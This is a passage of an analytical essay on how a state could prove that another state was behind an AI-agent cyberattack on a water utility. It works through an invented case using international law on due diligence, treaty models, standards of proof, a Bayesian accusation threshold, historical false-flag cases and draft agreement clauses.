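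The United States also did less to enforce the pledge than Obama's warnings had suggested. Paul Triolo, an analyst at the Eurasia Group, told the journalist Eric Geller that the response to APT10 "fell short of the full punitive response" that many officials wanted. He said Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin and other moderates had held back the harshest measures. Fear of sanctions may have reduced the hacking in 2015, but China had less reason to fear them by 2018.

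If A had promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" attacks by AI agents on water systems, B could cite an invoice and a message showing that an officer knew the target, even if the company had planned the attack itself. B would not have to prove a commercial motive, which was the hardest part of the case against APT10. But A could still say that its service had paid for other work and knew nothing about the attack.

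### What must a state do about attacks from its territory?

A state can also have duties concerning attackers it never supported. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain sued Albania before the ICJ. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but in 1949 the Court held Albania responsible because it had not warned the ships. The Court concluded from indirect evidence that Albania must have known about the minefield. It said that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

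The Court ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000, but Albania didn't settle the debt until the 1990s. The Court also held that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty. Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy had swept the channel without Albania's permission and collected mines as evidence. A government that breaks into foreign servers to find out who attacked it might face a similar complaint.

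In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans and Chinese, applied the principle to hacking. They agreed on 11 norms, including that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for "internationally wrongful acts" that use information and communications technologies. Chatham House notes that the group also said states "must not use proxies" to commit such acts and should seek to ensure that non-state actors don't use their territory to commit them. The United States and China welcomed the group's report in the same document that contained their pledge on commercial theft.

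Under another of the norms, which closely fits the invented case, a state should respond to appropriate requests for help when malicious activity from its territory targets another country's critical infrastructure. If B asked A to stop the company and A did nothing, B could show that A had ignored the norm without proving that A's intelligence service had ordered the attack.

The norm on territory uses the term "internationally wrongful act", which normally means an act of a state. A could therefore argue that a purely private attack on the utility was a crime but not an internationally wrongful act. On that reading, the norm would apply only when B could already connect the attack to a state. The ICJ's phrase in the Corfu Channel case is broader, and the experts' reference to non-state actors suggests that they did not intend such a narrow reading.

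Due diligence is the legal duty to take reasonable steps against such harm. A state that makes a proper effort can comply even if the attack succeeds, and how much it must do depends on its capacity. Chatham House's examples of such steps include making such attacks a crime, monitoring malicious activity and keeping an emergency response team that can quickly warn other countries. A poor country with few investigators would not have to do as much as the United States or China.

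In the invented case, A might have duties because the company is based there, and C because it hosts the company's servers. B could notify C during the attack and ask it to disconnect the servers and preserve their contents. C couldn't then claim ignorance. If C acted promptly, it would have met any duty it had, even if the pumps had already stopped, and B would have better evidence about A.

How useful the duty is to B depends on questions that governments haven't settled. They disagree about whether the duty applies only when a state knows of the attack, or also when it should have known. If knowledge is required, A could protect itself by not asking what its contractors were doing. Governments also disagree about whether a state must try to prevent attacks or only stop the ones it learns about. If an AI agent did its damage in twenty minutes, A would have little time to stop it, so B's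 complaint would mainly be about what A had failed to do beforehand or its refusal to investigate afterwards.

### Is the duty binding in cyberspace?

The UN norms are not legally binding, but states disagree about whether the older duty behind them already applies to hacking. Most states that have published their views on international law in cyberspace believe it does, according to Chatham House, as do the European Union and the African Union. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Israel and New Zealand do not regard the duty as part of customary law, the unwritten rules that arise when states consistently follow a practice because they believe the law requires it.

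Britain argued in 2021 that states had chosen to describe the duty as a voluntary norm, and that their practice did not yet establish a binding rule for cyberspace. Supporters reply that the duty comes with a state's control of its territory, so states don't have to establish it again for each new technology. Albania would not have escaped responsibility by showing that few governments had a settled practice on that type of mine.

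Both positions have some merit. The principle in the Corfu Channel case is general, but Albania only had to warn ships about a fixed danger near its coast. A state that hosts millions of rented servers has much more to watch, and a broad duty could give its government a reason to monitor everyone's traffic. A duty to act on specific, credible warnings would avoid most of that problem.

If the duty is binding, A's failure to act is itself a wrongful act, and B may be able to take countermeasures without proving that A was behind the attack. France and Switzerland have expressly claimed this right. But B's response would have to be proportionate to A's failure, which may be much less serious than ordering an attack. Scholars disagree about whether B could act directly against the company or only against A.

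B might also be able to plead necessity if it were in serious danger. Several European states, the EU and Japan accept that a state may sometimes do this in cyberspace, and it need not attribute the attack to anyone. Necessity might allow B to disable the server in C if the attack threatened an essential interest, nothing else would stop it and the response did not seriously damage another country's essential interests. A brief stoppage at one utility probably wouldn't meet these strict conditions.

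If the United States maintains its position that due diligence isn't binding in cyberspace, it can't easily accuse China of breaking international law by tolerating private hackers. It can still point to China's 2015 promise to help investigate and mitigate such activity, but that promise was also political, not legally binding.

### What would B have to prove under other treaties?

Governments have dealt with private actors more firmly in treaties on space and weapons. None of the four rules below covers attacks by AI agents, but each is a possible model:

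| Rule | What the state must do | What an accuser must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty (1967), Article VI | Answer for its national activities in space, including private ones; authorise and supervise the private ones | That the activity broke the treaty and was one of that state's national activities |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Article VII | Forbid people and companies to do what the treaty forbids states to do, with criminal penalties; not permit it in places under its control | That the state's law is missing or inadequate, or that the state permitted the activity |
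| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Articles III and IV | Not transfer these weapons to anyone; prohibit and prevent their development and production in places under its control | That the state made a transfer, or did not take the necessary measures |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) | Not support non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons; adopt and enforce laws and controls against them | That the state gave support, or did not adopt or enforce the laws and controls |

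The space rule would help B the most. Under Article VI, a state is responsible for national activities whether government agencies or "non-governmental entities" carry them out. If A had accepted the same rule for AI agents, B would need to show only that the intruder used AI and that a company from A ran it, not who the customer was or what the intelligence service had ordered. With 90% confidence in each of the two remaining steps, B would be 81% sure of its accusation instead of 66%.

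The rule grew out of a Cold War compromise. The Soviet Union wanted only governments to operate in space, while the United States wanted to allow companies too. They agreed to allow private activity as long as a state authorised it, supervised it and answered for it. This was easier to accept when almost nobody outside government could reach space. A rocket launch is also hard to hide, and a government can require a licence before it happens, whereas running an open-weight model doesn't require a facility as conspicuous as a launch site.

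Even in space law, "national activities" is unclear. It could cover whatever a country's citizens and companies do, or only what they do from its territory. In the invented case, A could argue that C is responsible because the servers are there, and C could argue that A is responsible because the company is based there. An AI agreement would need to specify which state is responsible or hold both responsible.

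The main objection is that A would also be responsible for companies it had nothing to do with. Under this rule, the United States would have had to answer for the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, although no American official is known to have ordered them. Governments that accepted the rule would probably want to license everyone who runs a capable agent, which would be a much larger commitment than a promise about their own conduct.

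The Chemical Weapons Convention requires less. A rule modelled on its Article VII would require A to make it a crime for anyone on its territory to attack water systems with an AI agent, and for its citizens to do so abroad, so the company's staff could not avoid the law by travelling to C. B could start by reading A's criminal code, without any forensic work. If A had no such law, B could establish a breach before any attack took place.

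If A did have the law, the company's crime alone would not put A in breach. B would have to show that A had permitted the attack somewhere under its control. A government could also pass a strict law that it never meant to enforce. Article VII also requires states to give each other legal assistance, so B could ask for the company's contracts and the contents of its computers. B could complain about an unexplained refusal, though the refusal wouldn't prove that A had ordered the attack.

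Article VII works together with Article I, under which a state may never "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention prohibits. If the AI agreement had the same rule, A could not defend itself by showing that its intelligence service had paid for the attack but left the company to run it. B would still need evidence linking the payment to the attack.

Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits a state from transferring these weapons, or equipment for them, "to any recipient whatsoever, directly or indirectly". A similar rule for AI would cover an intelligence service that gave a company an agent built for sabotage. It would be little use in the invented case, where the company downloaded its model from the internet. The convention also permits work with dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes such as vaccines, so a similar AI rule would presumably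 leave general-purpose models alone and cover only systems that somebody had prepared for attack.

Article IV requires states to "prohibit and prevent" the development and production of these weapons on their territory. A state needs more than a criminal law to meet the duty to prevent. B could ask whether A had inspected contractors it knew were developing agents for sabotage, or had acted on earlier warnings. But B would need some information about A's internal supervision, which A could keep secret.

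The history of the Biological Weapons Convention shows how much a duty depends on the means of checking compliance. After signing the convention in 1972, the Soviet Union hid a large biological weapons programme partly inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the convention had no inspectors to check their claim. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. Biopreparat belonged to the state, so the difficulty was finding evidence rather than meeting the legal test for attribution.

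Resolution 1540 followed another denial of state involvement. A smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. In February 2004 Khan confessed on television and said that his government had not authorised the sales, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Less than three months later, the Security Council required all states to refrain from providing "any form of support" to non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States also had to adopt and enforce laws against such activity, secure sensitive materials and control exports.

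The resolution defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". In an AI agreement, this definition would make it harder for A to deny responsibility. If A said the company had acted without authority, the company would be a non-state actor, and any help A's intelligence service had given it with the attack would be a breach. If A said the company had lawful authority, it would come close to admitting that the attack was its own. A's best answer would be that it had paid the company only for unrelated work, so B would still have to find out what the money was for.

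The Security Council could impose such a rule on every country without waiting for each to sign a treaty. But the United States and China could each veto a rule they disliked, as could France, Russia and the United Kingdom. The committee that follows up on Resolution 1540 collects reports and offers help, but it does not investigate accusations or punish states. Any of the five could also veto a resolution to enforce the rule. In 2022 the United States proposed stronger sanctions on North Korea in a draft that described hacking by the Lazarus Group in detail. The draft had strong support in the Council, but China and Russia vetoed it.

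## How much proof should an accusation need?

Because a permanent member can block action by the Security Council, B will usually have to judge its own evidence against A. It needs a standard of proof, which is how certain it must be before treating an allegation as established. If the standard is too low, B will sometimes accuse a state that did nothing, but if it is too high, A can break its promise and escape accusation because some doubt remains.

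### Which standards do courts and investigators use?

International law has no single standard of proof. Most of the range lies between these four:

| Standard | What it requires | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to believe | Enough reliable information for a sensible person to believe the allegation | UN fact-finding missions |
| Balance of probabilities | The allegation is more likely true than not | British and American courts in most civil cases |
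| Clear and convincing evidence | The allegation is much more likely true than not | The commission that decided claims from the 1998–2000 war between Eritrea and Ethiopia |
| Fully conclusive evidence | No reasonable doubt remains | The ICJ, for charges of exceptional gravity |

Courts rarely attach percentages to standards of proof. In 1978 Jack Weinstein, a federal judge in New York, surveyed the judges of his court. Those who gave figures put clear and convincing evidence at roughly 60 to 75%, and proof beyond reasonable doubt at 76 to 95%. The same evidence could therefore satisfy one judge but not another.

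The strictest standard comes from the ICJ's *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), the Srebrenica case. Bosnia needed "fully conclusive" evidence both that genocide had taken place and that it was Serbia's act. For the charge that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, the Court required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.

The Court kept these standards on 19 November 2026, when it ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against its Rohingya minority in 2017. The Court had never before held a state responsible for committing genocide, according to Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026). The legal scholar Marko Milanovic argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026) that "fully conclusive"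 evidence in practice means proof beyond reasonable doubt. He thinks the Court would require the same proof for war crimes and crimes against humanity.

Stopping the pumps at a water utility is much less grave, and the Court has never said how much proof such a charge would need. An older case suggests that B shouldn't expect an easy standard. In April 1988 a mine damaged an American frigate in the Persian Gulf. US forces attacked Iranian oil platforms in response, and Iran later sued. The United States pointed out that other mines in the area had serial numbers matching Iranian stock, but Iraq, then at war with Iran, had been laying mines too. In its *Oil Platforms* judgment of 2003, the Court called the evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained that the Court had not explained which standard of proof it was applying.

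Evidence gathered under a low standard of proof can still help in a case that requires a high one. The UN mission that investigated Myanmar needed only reasonable grounds for its findings, and Myanmar argued that "no reliance can be placed" on them, as Khan Khalid Adnan recounts in Opinio Juris' *From fact finding to fact proving at the ICJ* (2026). According to Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026), the Court still considered the mission's factual reports generally reliable because of their methods and corroboration, but gave no weight to outsiders' legal conclusions. B could treat a security company's report similarly, using the files the company recovered without adopting its opinion about the sponsor.

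### When can an accuser rely on inference?

An accuser seldom has direct proof of what another government ordered or knew. Britain had this difficulty in the Corfu Channel case, after mines in Albanian waters killed its sailors. It suggested that Yugoslavia had laid the mines in collusion with Albania, and had a witness, a former Yugoslav naval officer, who described mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav ships. But IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016) records that the judges said "a charge of such exceptional gravity" needed more certainty than Britain had provided.

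Britain also made a more modest claim, that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. A state has exclusive control within its own frontiers, so its victim may be unable to get direct proof of what happened there. For that reason, the Court held that the victim must have "more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence".

In the ICJ's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the judges let Britain rely on inference but did not lower the standard of proof. The inference had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt". Several facts supported the inference that Albania knew about the minelaying. It had been watching the channel closely and had fired at British warships there a few months before the mines exploded. Naval experts whom the Court sent to the coast also concluded that lookouts would have noticed anyone laying the mines. The judges did not require Albania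 to prove its innocence merely because the mines were in its waters.

The Court was less willing to draw conclusions from a refusal to hand over documents. It asked Britain for the Royal Navy's orders for the voyage, Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy, and the Court inferred nothing from the refusal. In the Srebrenica case, Serbia supplied records of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out. Bosnia asked the Court to demand the full text, but the Court declined, noting how much other evidence Bosnia had.

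Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) explains that the judges went further against Myanmar, drawing inferences more freely where it controlled the information, had kept investigators out or had failed to look into matters it knew about. Formally, the standard and the burden of proof stayed the same. The dissenting judges thought the majority had diluted the standard by adding up background evidence without excluding other reasonable explanations. The case is little help on proxies, since nobody disputed that the acts of Myanmar's security forces were the state's own.

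A controls its intelligence service's files much as Albania controlled its coast, so B has a good argument for using inference to show what A's officials knew. The argument is weaker for internet traffic, because an attack can pass through a country's servers without its government noticing. The UN experts who agreed the 2015 norms said that an attack's apparent origin in a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state, and that accusations "should be substantiated". B should therefore trace the attack to the company before asking anyone to infer what A knew.

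B must also consider who else could have ordered the attack. *The Only Reasonable Inference* (Klamberg, 2026) proposes that courts judging genocidal intent test whether the evidence supports an alternative explanation, and then whether that explanation rules out the accusation. The same test suits attribution. In the invented case, the company's other customers are a serious alternative only if something suggests that one of them wanted the pumps to stop. Even if the staff hoped to make money from the attack, A could still have ordered it.

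### What do governments accept in cyber cases?

Governments usually make hacking accusations outside court, where they hold themselves to looser rules. In 2016 Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said that a state must act reasonably when it gathers information and draws conclusions, but can't be required to be absolutely certain. He also said that international law doesn't oblige a state to reveal its evidence before it responds. Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, took the same position on disclosure in 2018, and France, Germany and the Netherlands have since done so too. China and Russia put more weight on the experts' statement that accusations should be substantiated.

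Intelligence agencies describe their certainty in terms that outsiders can easily misread. In February 2018 Britain said that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible for NotPetya, a phrase that British analysts usually reserve for a probability of about 95% or more. American agencies also give a level of confidence, which describes how good their evidence is. In January 2017 they published an assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election but withheld much of the evidence. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence that President Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the NSA had only moderate confidence. When agencies differ like this, a government can overstate its certainty by quoting only the most confident one.

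Secrecy protects B's sources, but it also makes B's mistakes harder for outsiders to catch. In the QTFY case, outsiders could spot the American exaggeration about the Senate because the FBI and its partners had published their timeline.

Some sanctions require a government to provide more proof. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2013 that the reasons for putting someone on a sanctions list need a sufficiently solid factual basis, which judges can check. The EU first used its cyber sanctions in July 2020, and the targets included Huaying Haitai and Chosun Expo, two companies from the earlier cases. EU law expressly distinguishes such sanctions from attributing an attack to a foreign state, so the EU could act against a contractor without proving whom it was working for.

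### When is B sure enough to accuse?

B can get a threshold by comparing the two mistakes it might make. Let F be the cost of a false accusation and M the cost of a missed violation, and let p be the probability that A is guilty. If B accuses A, the expected cost of being wrong is (1 − p) × F. If B stays silent, the expected cost is p × M. Accusing is better when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as saying that:

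p > F / (F + M)

The harm from a false accusation, F, includes A's retaliation, the damage to B's credibility and the escape of the real culprit. It may also include the collapse of the agreement, if A decides that B will blame it whether or not it complies. The harm from a missed violation, M, includes further attacks by A and by any other state that sees A get away with this one. If B thinks a false accusation would be three times as bad as a missed violation, the threshold is 0.75.

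The rule also explains why standards of proof differ. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.50, the balance of probabilities. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, his ratio gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 0.91, which is close to what several of Weinstein's colleagues wanted for a criminal conviction.

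The rule gives less support to the idea that a more serious charge always needs more proof. If an attack on a water system is ten times as grave as a stolen email, both F and M may be ten times as large, and the threshold stays the same. A higher standard makes sense only if the harm from a false accusation grows faster than the harm from a missed violation. That may well be true of charges that could start a war, but it is less obvious for a charge that B will make in a press release.

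Publishing evidence can lose B an intelligence source even when the accusation is right. If that source is worth 0.2 × M, the threshold rises from 0.75 to (3 + 0.2) / 4, or 0.80. B would also make a good number of mistakes with a threshold of 0.75. If it made 20 accusations and was 80% sure of each, it should expect four of them to be false.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose B has established that an AI agent stopped the pumps and that the company ran it, so the only open question is whether A directed the attack. Before looking at the remaining evidence, B's analysts put the probability that it did at 0.30. This estimate is called the prior. As odds, it is 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43.

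B then considers two pieces of evidence. The company has close ties to A's intelligence service, and the analysts think such ties are five times as likely if A directed the attack as if it didn't, so they multiply the odds by 5. The company's hacking methods also match those in earlier operations by A's service, which multiplies the odds by 3. The odds are now 0.43 × 5 × 3, or about 6.4, which is a probability of 0.87. This is above B's threshold of 0.75, so B can accuse A.

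Now suppose AI agents make tradecraft easy to imitate. B learns much less from a match, because it might also appear if somebody else had directed the attack, so the match's factor falls from 3 to 1.2. The odds are then about 2.6 and the probability is 0.72, just below the threshold, so the case fails. The actual size of the drop is unknown because the "Synthetic APTs" experiment didn't test whether imitation fools human analysts.

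B can still make its case by broadening the charge to say that A "directed or knowingly tolerated" the attack. This charge has a higher prior, say 0.60, because it covers everything in the narrower charge and more. If we keep the same factors of 5 and 1.2 for simplicity, the odds are 1.5 × 5 × 1.2 = 9, and the probability is 0.90. The company's ties might be weaker evidence of toleration than of direction, but the charge would still pass as long as their factor stayed above about 1.7.

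The wider charge helps B only if A has promised not to tolerate such attacks. If A promised only not to carry them out itself, the charge would still have a 90% chance of being true, but it wouldn't show that A had broken its promise.

The multiplication also assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, both if A directed the attack and if it didn't. In each case, learning about the ties must not change the probability of a match in tradecraft. This assumption could easily be false. i-Soon trained Chinese police officers to hack, so its methods might resemble theirs in a job for any customer. If the company in A had done the same, the matching tradecraft would add nothing to what B knew from the company's ties. Without the tradecraft, the probability that A directed the attack is 0.68. B would make a similar mistake if it counted two intelligence reports separately when both came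 from the same informant.

The prior is harder to agree on. B might take it from A's past behaviour, but A will reply that those earlier accusations were never proven. A friendly government might start from 0.10 and a hostile one from 0.50. The table gives their conclusions from the same evidence:

| Prior that A directed the attack | Result if tradecraft is hard to imitate (factor 3) | Result if it is easy to imitate (factor 1.2) |
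|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The most and least suspicious governments end up 31 percentage points apart when the evidence is strong and 46 points apart when it is weak. If AI weakens the evidence, accusations will depend more on what each government already thought of A, and B will find it harder to persuade anyone who didn't share its suspicions.

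B can't remove this disagreement, but it can publish its factors separately from its prior. An ally could then start from its own prior and see whether the evidence changes its mind. B must also avoid counting the same fact twice. If its analysts set the prior at 0.30 partly because A has a motive for attacking the utility, they can't count that motive again as evidence.

### Two warnings

The calculation is only as accurate as the factors used in it. Russian officers allegedly framed North Korea for the attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The malware, which researchers called Olympic Destroyer, knocked out the Wi-Fi and the Games' website during the opening ceremony on 9 February. Within days, security companies had found similarities between the malware and the work of North Korean, Chinese and Russian hackers.

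The best clue to who made Olympic Destroyer pointed to North Korea, but it was forged. Windows programs often contain a hidden record of the tools used to build them. Kaspersky found that this record in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one in malware from North Korea's Lazarus Group. Its researchers then noticed that the record described much older tools than the program required. Somebody had copied it from the Lazarus malware to mislead them. In October 2020, the United States indicted Russian GRU officers over both this attack and NotPetya.

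Suppose this record appears in 80% of North Korean malware and 1% of other malware. A match would multiply the odds of North Korean responsibility by 80. But if there is a 20% chance that another attacker would plant the record, the factor is only about 4. If the record was planted, an analyst who ignored forgery could be almost certain of the wrong answer. Distinctive clues are also the most tempting to forge, and anyone can copy them once researchers have published them.

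A false accusation could have done great harm, because North Korea had sent athletes to the Games and Kim Jong Un's sister was at the ceremony as part of a diplomatic opening between the two Koreas. No government formally accused North Korea, and within about two weeks American officials were telling reporters that Russia was responsible. Even a short wait was useful, because researchers could test the clue against the rest of the program.

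The second warning concerns whether a violation happened at all. In September 1981 US Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the United States had physical evidence of toxic weapons in Southeast Asia. The US government accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal toxins against Hmong villagers in Laos and people in Cambodia. Refugees had described a yellow substance, which became known as "yellow rain", falling from aircraft. Haig's evidence was a leaf and stem from Cambodia, in which an American laboratory had found unusual levels of the toxins.

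Other scientists soon found that the yellow spots were mostly pollen. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues argued that they were the droppings of wild honeybees, which fly out in swarms and defecate together. The US Army's own laboratory tested dozens of samples and could not confirm the toxins. American officials re-interviewed refugees and found many of their accounts unreliable. UN experts could not enter Laos or Cambodia, and their inquiry was inconclusive. There was no standing body to investigate chemical weapons use, as there is today. The United States has never withdrawn the accusation, and a few researchers still think that some kind of attack took place.

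Haig made the accusation before anyone had checked how often yellow spots and fungal toxins occurred naturally in the region. Without that figure, nobody could know how much finding them should change the odds that an attack had happened. The samples also didn't independently confirm the refugees' accounts, because people who believed that yellow spots were poison collected them as evidence of attacks. B could repeat Haig's mistake if it treated a rapid burst of commands as proof of an AI agent without checking how often ordinary scripts produce such bursts.

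In both cases, a person could have followed the decision rule carefully and still been confident in a wrong conclusion, though neither case shows that the rule itself is wrong. B can partly protect itself by asking a second team to explain the evidence without A's involvement. If that team finds that forgery or a natural cause could plausibly explain the evidence, B should reduce its factors before comparing the result with the threshold.

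### Should a private question need as much proof as sanctions?

B doesn't have to choose between a public accusation and silence. It can ask A a question in private, and if the question turns out to be unfounded, little harm is done. Sanctions on an innocent state would cost far more. Since F differs so much, each step should have its own threshold. In this illustration, M is the cost of wrongly failing to take the step:

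| Step | What B must believe | F compared with M | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private question to A | A knows something about the attack | One quarter | 0.20 |
| Formal request to preserve and share records | The company carried out the attack | One half | 0.33 |
| Public accusation | A directed the attack, or knowingly tolerated it | Three times | 0.75 |
| Sanctions on A | The same | Nineteen times | 0.95 |

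The wider charge has a probability of 0.90, which is enough for B to accuse A publicly but not to impose sanctions. B should not say publicly that A directed the attack, because that narrower charge has a probability of only 0.72.

The law on genocide already has thresholds of this kind. According to Aceris Law, the ICJ distinguished the proof it needed in court from the lower threshold at which a state must investigate. Akin gives that lower threshold as reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody has committed genocide or a related offence. A government therefore can't refuse to investigate just because the offence hasn't been proved.

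Graduated standards have risks. A private question can leak and become a public accusation that B was not ready to make. If A is guilty, the question also warns it, and its company may start deleting files. B should therefore secure what evidence it can before asking, for example by asking C to copy the rented servers. If questions are easy to ask, governments may ask so many that the other side stops taking them seriously.

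A formal request still has value if A ignores it. In January 2020 the ICJ ordered Myanmar to preserve evidence, and in its final judgment the court found that Myanmar's failure to do so was a separate breach. A request from B wouldn't have the force of a court order unless A had agreed to a duty to preserve records.

A refusal might also be weak evidence about the attack itself. Suppose that guilty states refuse such requests 90% of the time and innocent ones 60%, because innocent states have secrets too. A refusal would then multiply the odds of guilt by 1.5. In the illustrative case, the probability that A directed the attack would rise from 0.72 to 0.79, enough for a public accusation. But if innocent states refuse as often as guilty ones, the probability stays at 0.72. Nobody has measured how often innocent states refuse.

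## Which rules and institutions would an AI agreement need?

In the invented case, B was only about 66% sure that A had broken its promise about AI agents, partly because the promise's wording required B to prove so much. Different wording would have required less proof. The clauses below are also invented, and each would bind A and B equally.

| Subject | Draft clause |
|---|---|
| The act | No party will disrupt another's water or power supply through a computer network, whatever software or AI model it uses. |
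| The people | This covers a party's own agencies, anyone it pays or tasks to hack, directly or through others, and any hackers it knowingly shelters. |
| The answer | A party that receives a specific complaint will secure the evidence within two days and reply within 30. |
| Refusal | If a party refuses without good reason, the others may count the refusal as evidence against it. |
| Records | Each party will make companies that rent out computers or distribute models keep customer records for a year and produce them for a valid request. |
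| Responses | The better the proof, the stronger the response a party may take. |

### Which acts, and whose?

If the agreement prohibits the damage itself, B doesn't have to show that the intruder used AI. If B is 90% confident in each of the three remaining steps, it is about 73% sure of its accusation, compared with 66% with four steps. A can no longer argue about whether the software counted as an agent or which country's model it ran on. A can still claim that the pumps failed by themselves, so B will need evidence from engineers as well as log files.

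The rule would then cover hacking in general, and the armed forces of both countries would probably object. They may want to be able to cut off an enemy's electricity in a war, and would ask for an exception. The clause also misses preparation, such as when an agent maps a utility's network and leaves itself a way back in without stopping any pumps. The US government accuses China of this kind of preparation in the Volt Typhoon case, so American negotiators would want the clause to cover it. But spies break into networks in much the same way, and neither country will give up spying.

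Some promises can't be checked by inspecting the damage from an attack. A missile leaves the same hole in a ship whether a person or a program chose the target. Checking the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions would require records of how the attacker made the decision, which the victim can't collect.

Drafters would also have to decide how the clause treats accidents. If it covers only deliberate disruption, A can again say that its agent misbehaved. If it covers every disruption, a contractor's test that went wrong could put a government in breach of the agreement. One compromise is to cover accidents but require only an explanation and payment for the damage.

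The clause on people would help B more. B would have to show that the company ran the agent and that A's service was paying the company to hack at the time, but not who had ordered this particular job. Invoices are good evidence of a business relationship, so suppose B is 95% sure of the payments. If B is 90% sure that the company ran the agent, its confidence in the whole accusation is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%.

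The words "to hack" matter because OpenAI won a contract with the US Defense Department in 2025. If any payment were enough, the United States might have to answer for whatever OpenAI's agents did. Even with those words, China would have to answer for contractors like i-Soon that allegedly broke into networks first and looked for a buyer later, and the United States would have to answer for the private work of Cyber Command's contractors. Both might call this unfair, but either could avoid the risk by no longer hiring hackers who take other customers.

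The obvious way for A to get around this is to pay through somebody else. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, described in July 2026 how restricted companies do this. OpenAI and Google had reportedly supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, although all three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely military ties. The think tank wants sellers to find out who really owns each customer, all the way down the chain. The words "directly or through others" would cover indirect payments, but B would still have to trace them.

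To prove that A "knowingly shelters" the company, B can first make sure that A knows by sending it a notice that names the company and its servers. If the attacks continue, A can say that the notice was wrong or that its police are investigating, but it can't claim that it was never told.

### What must A answer, and what if it refuses?

If an AI agreement set a deadline for answering questions about suspected violations, the state that asked could prove a breach by showing that the deadline had passed without an answer. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires a state to answer another member's request for clarification within ten days. If the 2015 US–China pledge had included a deadline, China's reported failure to respond about Boyusec would have been a clear breach, regardless of who had hired the hackers.

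A could meet the deadline with a one-page denial, so the clause should specify what a reply must contain, such as whom A questioned, which records it secured and which it is withholding. Securing evidence early is less controversial. Under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a member that preserves computer data at another member's request must keep it for at least 60 days. The United States belongs to the convention, but China does not.

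In the earlier illustration, a refusal raised B's confidence that A had directed the attack from 0.72 to only 0.79, because innocent states refused 60% of the time and guilty ones 90%. If the agreement cut innocent states' refusal rate to 10%, the same refusal would raise B's confidence to 0.96. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that in nuclear non-proliferation, others can presume that a state that won't cooperate is hiding a violation. It adds that an agreement could make the refusal itself a breach.

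Innocent states would refuse less often if they could answer without giving away secrets. A neutral examiner could check records of the intelligence service's payments to the company and report only whether any matched the attack. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is hopeful that new tools will allow checks on AI without exposing what states and firms want to hide. But guilty states would also adapt. If they learned to hand over doctored files and refused only 20% of the time, a refusal would raise B's confidence only to 0.84.

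Iraq is the strongest argument against this clause. In 2002 and 2003, American officials treated Saddam Hussein's evasions as a sign that he was hiding chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors who searched the country after the invasion found no stockpiles and concluded that he had stayed ambiguous about his weapons partly to deter Iran. An agreement could limit the danger of such a mistake by letting B infer a violation from A's evasions only when B already has good evidence against A, and by barring sanctions based on that inference alone.

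### Which records should companies keep?

In the invented case, the most useful records belong to the firm in C that rented out the server. If that firm had to check customers' identities and keep payment and connection records, B would have a better chance of tracing the server to the company. Hakmeh and colleagues recommend that infrastructure providers also report proxies they detect and preserve the evidence. They also want providers to agree on procedures with the police in advance, because a provider that hurriedly shuts down a server may destroy evidence that investigators need.

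The clause binds C only if C has joined the agreement. The company could also use a stolen identity or run everything on its own machines. Privacy groups would reasonably object that governments could use the records against dissidents. Drafters could partly address this objection by requiring firms to keep names, payments and connection times but to save prompts only after a specific complaint.

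The records of model repositories, the websites that distribute open-weight models, are much less useful. They might show that the company downloaded a model, along with thousands of other people, but they wouldn't show copies that people passed to each other directly. In November 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and of the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned that people can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. A repository could usefully record who uploaded a model, which is a much shorter list than who downloaded it.

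### How should proof and responses fit together?

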